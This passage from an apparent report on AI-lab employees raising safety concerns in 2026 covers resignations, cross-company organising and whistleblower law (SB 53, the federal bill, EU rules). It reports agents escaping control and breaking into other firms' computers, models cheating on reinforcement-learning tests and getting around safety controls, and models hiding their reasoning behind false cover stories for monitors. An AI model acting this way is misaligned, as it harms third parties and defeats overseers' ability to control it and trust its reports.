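Leahy's explanation fits the research on silence, but hundreds of AI researchers had already signed a public letter in July, and Balesni had posted his own estimate of the chance of extinction while he worked at OpenAI. Coxon probably affected the size of the audience more than what people were willing to say.

That audience included politicians. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) described the reaction as broader than after earlier warnings from AI staff, because it drew in members of Congress who rarely join debates about AI. Most were Democrats, but Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Coxon's resignation brought attention to legislation that others had already begun. Cruz's colleague John Thune had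 been working on the catastrophic risks bill since before July, and six members of the House had already proposed compulsory security audits.

### Coxon as a witness

Five days after accusing the two companies of gambling with people's lives, Coxon suggested on NBC's *Meet the Press* that Congress should let the laboratories regulate themselves while it worked on a longer-term framework. He thought their leaders were "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down. These positions are compatible if he believes that the executives mean well but competition stops them from slowing down. Still, his advice is strange, because companies regulating themselves would face the same competition unless they all agreed to slow down.

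On 5 October Jacob Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who wanted to pass a package of AI bills and rejected self-regulation outright. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he told the council that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system. He thought the "kill switch" the council was considering to shut down rogue AI systems might help in the short term, but that the development of the most advanced models had to slow down. Kokotajlo testified remotely, as did Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal and had since left DeepMind.

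OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, whose team tests models for dangerous abilities. Former employees and their companies appeared before the same officials on the same day, which happened in few of the other protests in 2026.

Coxon's finances also became part of the argument. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any equity vests, and he left after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had expected in 2024 to lose equity he had already earned. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. When the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford in November why he hadn't given them up, he answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it’s blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he said he would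 donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything.

He then changed his mind. The blogger Zvi noted later that month that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which must mean his OpenAI shares because he never received any from Anthropic. The pledge answers Reich's objection, although Coxon gives up nothing until he carries it out. The shares were never strong evidence that he was insincere, because a shareholder who wanted the price to rise might exaggerate AI's power but would be unlikely to call for a slowdown.

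### How staff of rival companies organise

Coxon's posts started conversations at OpenAI, Meta and Google as well as Anthropic. A dozen employees of these companies told The New York Times that people were using office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to raise awareness of the risks.

Staff have a practical reason to organise across companies, because a researcher who persuades only her own employer to slow down may hand the lead to a competitor. Her managers can always raise this objection, and she can answer it better if she knows that researchers at the competitor are pressing for the same thing. Executives find it harder to talk to competitors about slowing down. The Irish Times reports that the companies feared that agreeing to pause could break antitrust law or let Chinese firms catch up.

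Employees can't commit their companies to anything, and they can't tell outsiders most of what they know. A chat between researchers at two laboratories can easily move from whether AI is dangerous to which new technique is making it dangerous, and that technique is a trade secret. After OpenAI objected to Korbak's and Balesni's Signal chats, anyone in a similar chat with a rival's employees had reason to check their own messages for confidential information.

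Nine people told The New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already met after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do. After Coxon resigned, some asked their top executives for a pause. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also gave his support.

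The executives had reasons besides the staff's requests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules because, The Korea Times reports, it was concerned that AI could speed up its own development. The essay was long, so work on it may have begun before Coxon posted anything. The staff's requests probably made it easier for executives to say publicly what some of them already thought.

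The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is an attempt to make this organising last. Pamela Mishkin, who had left OpenAI, announced it on X two days after Coxon resigned. It began as an informal side project and aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Those commitments give staff a more definite standard than Coxon's complaint about irresponsibility did. If a company has promised outside evaluators a certain kind of access, for instance, staff can check whether the evaluators get it. Such a group can do little about dangers that no company's promises cover, and a company that expects to be held to its promises may make fewer.

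Mishkin said that people at AI companies might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". There were already many efforts like the coalition. Some workers joked to colleagues that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they belonged to.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of those letters, "Pacing the Frontier", was published in July. Its signers wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems help build their successors. They also wanted governments to agree on technical standards for building, testing and using advanced AI.

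More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reported on it, and by 9 September Nolan put the number at more than 1,300. The signers worked for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Business Today lists Amodei among them, along with Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

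A chief executive could sign the letter because it asked only the government to act, and it requested the means to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. Google's leaders, by contrast, could not have endorsed the staff letters against Maven or the classified contract without agreeing to lose the business.

An Anthropic employee who signs a letter that Amodei has signed takes hardly any risk, unlike the engineer in the earlier worked example. So the number of signatures is weak evidence of dissent against management, though it is good evidence that many researchers want governments to be able to slow AI development. The count also doesn't show how strongly signers disagree with their employers, since a researcher who wanted hers to stop training models immediately might have signed only because nothing stronger was available.

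The companies' later actions were mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, partly because of concerns like those in the letter. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model. A company gives up much less by supporting a future slowdown that applies to everyone than by stopping its own next model.

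### Doubts about unreleased models

By November some staff were arguing about whether to release new models at all. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

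The sources described two technical difficulties. First, companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. This can include getting around safety controls. Second, researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the model's written reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Korbak and Balesni had worried about this loss of visibility in the summer.

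An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson denied that employees had these doubts. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that no executive answered the sources' further charge that leaders would choose profit over safety.

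Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good objection to one proposed solution, that companies keep their best models to themselves and sell only limited products based on them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. A company that used its strongest models only for its own research would avoid misuse by customers but still face most of the danger of losing control.

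Mills names none of the employees who spoke to her. They had an obvious reason to stay anonymous less than two months after the dismissals at OpenAI, but their anonymity limits what readers can learn. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story and makes it very likely that the debates took place. It doesn't show how common the doubts are, since the two companies employ thousands of people and some of the sources worked for neither. People who want a slowdown also have more reason to call a reporter than people who think the models are fine. Mills doesn't distinguish between the two companies, so a reader can't tell whether the false cover stories appeared at both.

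Some of the account matches what people have said under their own names. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", and OpenAI's chief scientist had acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Outside evaluators could test the claims about hidden reasoning directly, but at least one, Transluce, can't publish results about OpenAI's internal models, which are the ones in dispute.

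Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. A hearing would let lawmakers ask witnesses which company and model they meant, but it would also remove the anonymity that let many of the employees talk.

### When alarm suits the company

Some critics distrust warnings from AI companies and their staff. A company that says its product could end humanity is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon anticipated this suspicion when he wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt".

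A 2022 survey that Nolan cites is good evidence for his point. AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers how likely advances in AI were to lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 5%, rising to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. The researchers answered long before Anthropic or OpenAI had shares to sell to the public, so the companies' marketing departments did not invent the belief, though a company can still make use of a sincere belief.

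Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement from a digital rights group, combines the two views in its title. It came out two days after Amodei's essay, when the heads of the leading companies sounded much more alarmed than before. An executive who warns of disaster may be right about the danger and still want rules that suit his company. For example, a slowdown that applied to every company would protect whichever one was ahead when it began.

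One way to test a company's public warnings is to compare them with its lobbying. In the autumn of 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing people. By his account, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced one court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The court's order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or accept independent evaluations.

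Wiblin found this odd from a company whose chief executive thinks there is a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". He could see why Anthropic didn't want to give federal officials much discretion, because parts of the Trump administration had been very hostile to it, but he thought the company could have left the power with the states. Amodei conceded that Anthropic should have handled the matter better, which he put down to communication, and the company said it would rewrite the part about state laws. The bill suggests that an employee who hears her chief executive warn about AI shouldn't assume that his lobbyists are asking for strong limits on it, though it doesn't prove that Amodei's warnings were insincere.

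### Leaving or staying

Someone who resigns can speak to reporters and legislators without asking permission, and people pay attention to a person who has given up a well-paid job. In one night, Coxon reached an audience that staff letters had not reached in years. But what a former employee knows goes out of date quickly. By late November, people still close to the new models were telling Axios about them, and Coxon could have seen those models only if work on them began before he left.

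Researchers who stay keep their access and can change a design before anyone outside hears of it. They also make the company look better. Anthropic can point to Hubinger and Marks as proof that it employs serious critics and lets them speak, which helps it recruit more people like them, some of whom will build more powerful models. Coxon worried that safety researchers were complicit because they were contributing to the race, whatever they thought of it.

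Researchers who stay despite their worries reason much as the company does. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff believed the company should stay ahead because its rivals would be less careful. A researcher can likewise tell herself that her replacement would be less careful than she is, and she may be right. But if every worried person at every laboratory reasons this way, they will all stay and no laboratory will slow down.

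Whether a researcher should resign ought to depend partly on her job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the labour going into the race he objected to. When Sharma left, Anthropic lost someone who looked for dangers and might have found one. A safety researcher therefore gives up more influence by leaving than someone who trains models does, unless her managers have already stopped listening to her.

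Wiblin argues that staff should object loudly inside their companies and sometimes quit and speak publicly. He thinks this has worked well for the modest effort involved, partly because companies fear their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys and go elsewhere. For that reason, he urged Anthropic's staff to complain about the draft bill. The September episode fits his argument. Coxon's resignation attracted the attention, but Hubinger and Marks made it hard to dismiss him as one disaffected man, which they could do only because they had stayed.

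Coxon has become less certain that he was right to leave. He said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. But a laboratory could hesitate to hire someone who had told 100 million people what his colleagues said in private.

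## What whistleblower laws and company reporting channels protect

Coxon accused two AI companies of gambling with people's lives, but he didn't accuse either of breaking a law, so most American whistleblower law would have done little to protect him. California's general rule, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, forbids employers to punish an employee for telling a manager or a government agency about something the employee reasonably believes is illegal. It protects an engineer who reports faked accounts, but it protects one who reports that a new model could help someone make a weapon only if a law forbids what the company is doing, and often none does.

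Federal law has the same gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, as well as those who report lawbreaking. Private-sector staff have to rely on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. The OpenAI whistleblowers who went to the SEC in 2024 could use one of these laws because their complaint was about contracts. These laws probably would not have covered a complaint about a dangerous model.

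### What California's SB 53 covers

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies have trained bigger models since, so that list is probably out of date. They don't always publish how much computing power they used, so employees elsewhere may have to find out from inside the company whether the law applies.

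SB 53's main innovation is that some employees can report a danger that breaks no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), but that belief doesn't have to be correct.

The definition of catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces, is much narrower than the everyday meaning. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

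- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI points out some odd gaps in this coverage. A risk of 49 deaths isn't covered, and a risk of hundreds of deaths that would happen separately may not be either. A cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out doesn't count, however large. By comparison, New York's existing whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. Researchers can seldom calculate how many people a new kind of failure would hurt, and the institute worries that this uncertainty will keep them quiet.

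The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the test could be to apply. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the company's agents might escape and break into another firm's computers. An autonomous cyberattack by models that have evaded control is the kind of event the test covers, but she would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. She could have argued that agents capable of this break-in were capable of much worse ones, and OpenAI could have called that speculation. Sayidali and colleagues use the same attack to argue that a substantial and specific danger should be enough, without a casualty threshold.

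### Who may report, and to whom

Only "covered employees" can use the rule about dangers, meaning staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping control and causing death or injury, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) if the theft causes harm. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading of the definition includes anyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading could include only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

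A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, or who studies biased outputs could easily fall outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee. The law therefore gives much more protection to researchers worried about catastrophe than to those, like Gebru, who work on harm that AI causes now.

California's SB 53 does not protect contractors either. Legislators removed them from the bill to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the amended text, *SB 53* (2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticises the late changes for narrowing who was eligible. This matters because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for flaws by attacking them. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really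 an employee and is therefore covered.

A covered employee can take her concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, and it may not include members of Congress, since the law doesn't define "federal authority".

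The general rule still protects all other employees who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 expanded what they can report by placing new legal duties on AI companies. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Any employee who reasonably believes that her company has violated these requirements can report it to the authorities, whatever her job is.

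SB 53 could help some of the people who told Axios in November that internal models were hiding their reasoning behind cover stories. The law's critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An employee who thought her company had seen such an incident and not reported it would have had legal protection under SB 53 for telling the attorney general, but not for telling Axios.

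But SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a company must promise in its framework. A company that promises little gives its employees little to report.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must let covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

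An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" for SB 53 to protect her from retaliation. Someone sincerely worried about a vague danger could use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law if managers worked out who she was and fired her. Managers might easily identify her, because a report about an obscure technical problem may have only three or four possible authors. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company to look for the author.

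Employees who sue have an advantage over those in the earlier dismissal cases. A researcher who warned of a catastrophic risk and then lost her job would have to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It would therefore have a strong reason to produce its records of how it treated people who broke the same rule but criticized the company less, which outsiders never saw in the earlier cases.

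A judge can also temporarily order the company to undo the punishment while the case continues. In deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The official penalty for violating California's whistleblower protections is weak. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. By contrast, violations of SB 53's transparency rules can carry penalties of up to $1 million. The fear of a lawsuit, with its damages and publicity, probably deters large companies much more than the $10,000 fine.

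Protection from retaliation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the warning. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous project breaks no law.

### Acting together under labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer can't legally fire two engineers for complaining together about their hours. The labour board filed its 2020 complaint against Google under this Act.

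But the Act protects people's interests as workers, and a model's danger to the public may not count as one. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed employees to distribute a newsletter at work about political matters such as the minimum wage, but accepted that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), it let a television station dismiss technicians who handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention their contract dispute. A staff letter warning that a chatbot could hurt its users seems similar to those leaflets. Employees would have a stronger case if they asked for something that affected their own work, such as a right to refuse military projects.

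Supervisors don't have this protection. The Act defines them as people with authority to do things like hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, using independent judgement. A senior researcher without such authority still counts as an employee, whatever her title. But the head of a safety team, who may know most about a danger and have the best access to executives, can lose the protection because she manages three people.

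### Four examples

These examples apply the law as of late 2026 to events like those at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which happened before SB 53 existed. They assume SB 53 covers the employer. No court appears to have interpreted SB 53's whistleblower provisions yet, so the answers are only probable.

| Example | Does SB 53 protect it? | Other possible protection | Unsettled question |
|---|---|---|---|
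| A manager's message to a staff list | Probably not | Discrimination law, for some of the content | Does posting to a list that executives read count as telling someone with authority? |
| A chat with an authorised outside evaluator | Probably not, though an earlier warning to a manager may qualify | Little | Which of the two led to the dismissal? |
| A public resignation post | Probably not | Little in the US | Is a former employee a "covered employee"? |
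| An objection to political donations | No | California's protection of employees' political activity | Is a group objection to an executive's gift about working conditions? |

Gebru's message to the Brain Women and Allies staff list was mostly about hiring, diversity programmes and an order to retract a paper, and didn't describe a catastrophic risk. Most of the hundreds of people who read it had no authority to investigate a complaint. Because Gebru was a manager, she probably couldn't rely on the right to collective action.

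She would have had a better argument under discrimination law, which also protects managers. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 and California's equivalent forbid employers to punish employees for opposing what they reasonably believe is illegal discrimination. Google could reply that criticising a diversity programme isn't the same as alleging discrimination, and that it objected to how she made the criticism. A manager on a safety team who wanted to warn people about a dangerous model would be much safer telling her own boss before writing to a mailing list.

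**Talking to an authorised outside evaluator.** As a safety researcher, Korbak was probably a covered employee under SB 53, and his worries about monitoring OpenAI's models might have given him reason to believe there was a catastrophic risk. But METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it about the risk isn't a protected report under the law. OpenAI's permission to speak to METR would help Korbak show that he had followed company rules, but it wouldn't give him SB 53's protection against punishment by OpenAI.

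Korbak also warned people inside OpenAI, and a warning to a manager can qualify for legal protection. If he sued and showed that such a warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him for the Signal messages alone. A court would probably have to decide how much weight to give those messages, some of which no longer exist.

SB 53 wouldn't protect Coxon's public resignation posts, because it doesn't cover disclosures to the public. His job was to train models, so he may not have been a covered employee even before he left. He believed AI could kill everyone, which is an enormous danger but may not be specific enough to qualify. He would have had a better claim if he had written to the attorney general about a particular model before resigning, though far fewer people would have heard him.

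Someone who has already resigned can't be fired, so the bigger risk is a lawsuit for revealing confidential information. Coxon seems to have reduced that risk by writing mainly about what people believed. His later testimony to the New York City Council doesn't clearly fit California's law either, because Section 1102.5 protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing only if the testimony concerns a violation of law.

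**An objection to political donations.** The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was legal and not directly related to a catastrophic incident, so SB 53 doesn't cover employees who complained about it. They could try to rely on labour law, since some argued that the donations were driving away colleagues, but a labour board might find this too remote from pay and conditions. If an employee had evidence that OpenAI had secretly funded the group in breach of election law, the ordinary rule about lawbreaking would cover reporting it to the authorities.

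Employees who gave money to the rival Guardrails Alliance have stronger protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or influence them by threatening dismissal. A researcher who donates $5,000 to oppose her company's president therefore probably has more legal protection than one who tells colleagues on Slack why the president is wrong.

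### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress could settle some of these questions. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. Later that year, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

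The bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It sets no 50-casualty threshold. An employee might still have to dispute whether the company had responded properly, since most laboratories could produce some plan for a known danger.

The federal bill S. 1792 would cover former employees, which SB 53 doesn't clearly do. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it would also cover independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say a later version of the text added them. According to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), the bill would protect people who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. It still wouldn't protect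 a post on X or, apparently, a conversation with METR.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department didn't act. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies and says employees couldn't sign these rights away. A contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement, in which people gave up their retaliation claims, might not have blocked a claim under this Act.

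Double back pay may not cover the losses of people who earn much of their income in shares. The engineer in the earlier example would get $400,000, which is twice her lost pay but only a third of her total loss, unless the court also counted her unvested shares. Getting her job back would matter more because the shares could start vesting again. The bill includes no whistleblower reward like the SEC's.

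By early November 2026 the bill had not passed. In late September Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in January, supporters will have to start again in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill already has sponsors from both parties, so the change may not affect its chances much.

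Another federal proposal could weaken SB 53. The House's FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own rules for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Even if Congress left SB 53's section on retaliation alone, employees in California would then have fewer state rules whose violations they could report. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. The same article describes a Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state Senate after the White House announced its opposition.

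### Europe's wider protection

The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Like most American law, it protects people who report lawbreaking, but its protection is broader for two reasons. It also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly violating it. And the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, so ignoring a grave danger may be illegal in Europe even when it would be legal in the United States.

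The directive protects contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, which could be important in places where both spouses often work in AI, as the Institute for Law & AI says is the case in the Bay Area. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. If she loses her job after reporting, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves it had another justified reason. Under SB 53, by contrast, she must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal.

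She can go directly to an authority without telling her employer. In some cases she can also go public, such as when an authority failed to act on her report in time or the public is in imminent danger. A resignation post like Coxon's would still have trouble qualifying for protection, because it didn't allege a breach of the AI Act and he apparently hadn't tried an official channel.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets people who report anonymously exchange encrypted messages with the Office's staff. It opened more than eight months before the directive covered the AI Act, so early users' main protection was their anonymity.

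That may remain the best protection for people in California. They can report a model sold in Europe to the EU's AI Office, but an EU directive wouldn't necessarily help them in a dispute with an American employer in an American court. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law protects them if they make a qualifying report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even when nobody has broken a law.

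### What the companies promise

Company policies can protect more than the law requires. Until recently, outsiders could not compare most of them. In its July 2025 AI safety index, the Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven developers, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. AIWI still rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive after its 2026 revision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
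|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Raising Concerns Policy, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 version | Google's general code of conduct |
| Who receives a report | A manager, the Compliance team or an anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if the employee prefers | A manager, personnel staff or Google's ethics and business integrity team |
| Does the board see it? | Compliance may pass a safety concern to a board committee | The officer regularly reports substantial breaches of the policy. A complaint about the officer can go to directors | The code sets out no specific route for AI safety concerns |
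| May outsiders hear of it? | Regulators may. Leaks to the media are misconduct | Anthropic promises that non-disparagement terms won't stop people from publicly raising safety concerns | Employees may take suspected lawbreaking to a government agency |

Anthropic's promise about public criticism is the most generous in the table, but it covers only one kind of contract and doesn't permit anyone to reveal secrets. Its reporting process is also narrower than OpenAI's, since it deals with breaches of Anthropic's own safety policy. A researcher who thought the policy itself was too weak would have to raise that another way.

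DeepMind's researchers have the least public guidance on how to raise concerns. Google's general code of conduct is designed for problems such as bribery and harassment, and someone worried about a model's behaviour might not know whether the ethics team would understand the complaint. Google may have more detailed internal procedures that outsiders can't see.

SB 53 now overrides some of these differences. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for answering a safety concern, but if a covered employee anonymously reports a qualifying danger, the law requires the company to update her monthly and show the report to its directors within the quarter. The same requirements would apply to Anthropic and Google if they meet the law's thresholds. How a company handles concerns that don't qualify, including most about bias, advertising or military work, still depends on what it has chosen to promise.

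### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to let every employee decide what to reveal. Leaking a trade secret can cost the company money. If the secret is a new training method, the leak might also help a rival build a dangerous model sooner, even if it was intended to make AI safer. Some safety findings are dangerous in themselves. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be useful to terrorists as well as regulators.

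Lawmakers are also seeking more secrecy from AI companies. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large military AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and guard against insider threats. They would also have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute risk to national security. If the bill passed, companies would have more reason to investigate employees' private chats with outsiders, even if an employee was only asking for advice on safety.

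These are strong arguments against leaks to the press but much weaker ones against reports to officials. California's SB 53 addresses them by exempting whistleblower reports to the attorney general from the state's public records law. It also requires officials who pass a report on to consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 likewise lets people reveal a trade secret to the government in confidence. But it covers only reports of a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law can't rely on it.

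Protecting employees' conversations with outside evaluators is harder. Evaluators need confidential information to do their work, and a company can't easily cooperate with them if it doesn't trust its own staff to respect limits on what they share. OpenAI's research leaders made this point when they defended the October dismissals, writing that the company could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Legislators could address this by protecting only conversations with approved evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements, but the company would still choose the evaluators and could exclude those it expected to be critical.

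Employers also worry about unfounded accusations. An anonymous report can damage a colleague who has no chance to question the accuser, and an employee who expects to be fired might file one to make the company hesitate to fire her. Under SB 53, she would only need to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, while the company would have to meet a much higher standard of proof. An employer with a good reason for firing her but poor records could lose. The law does require reasonable cause for a report, and even a temporary court order doesn't stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct.

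Nobody yet knows how common groundless reports are. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

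## What interviews, surveys and accident inquiries say about silence at work

California's yearly figures on warnings from AI staff won't include a researcher who settles a problem with her manager, or one who never mentions it. Such people don't appear in the news either. Gebru, Korbak and Coxon became known because each left or lost a job.

An invented example shows how misleading the known cases could be. Suppose 100 employees each notice a different safety problem. Half say nothing. The other 50 tell their managers, who fix 40 of the problems and ignore ten. Two of the people whose warnings were ignored go public, and the company fires one of them. A newspaper reader would learn of two ignored warnings and see that half of the people who gave them lost their jobs. But managers fixed 80% of the problems they heard about, and the company fired only 2% of the people who spoke up. The reader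 would overestimate the danger of speaking up and would not know about the 50 problems that nobody reported.

Collections of cases have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) cites press reports about companies such as Google and Meta, so a company that many journalists follow could look worse than one they ignore. AIWI has gathered the stories of six named and 16 anonymous whistleblowers from AI and other large technology companies. One of them gave US regulators safety reports that contributed to the recall of two million vehicles, but most warnings probably achieve much less.

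### Four studies of people with ethical concerns

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by starting from people's jobs or worries instead of public quarrels. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (*Owning Ethics*, 2019) interviewed "ethics owners", people who had taken responsibility for ethics at technology companies. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2020) spoke to staff who were trying to make AI products fair and accountable. Ali, Christin and colleagues (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023) studied people with similar jobs. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (*It's about power*, 2023) asked software engineers of all kinds whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on.

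| Study | Sample and method | Main finding | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
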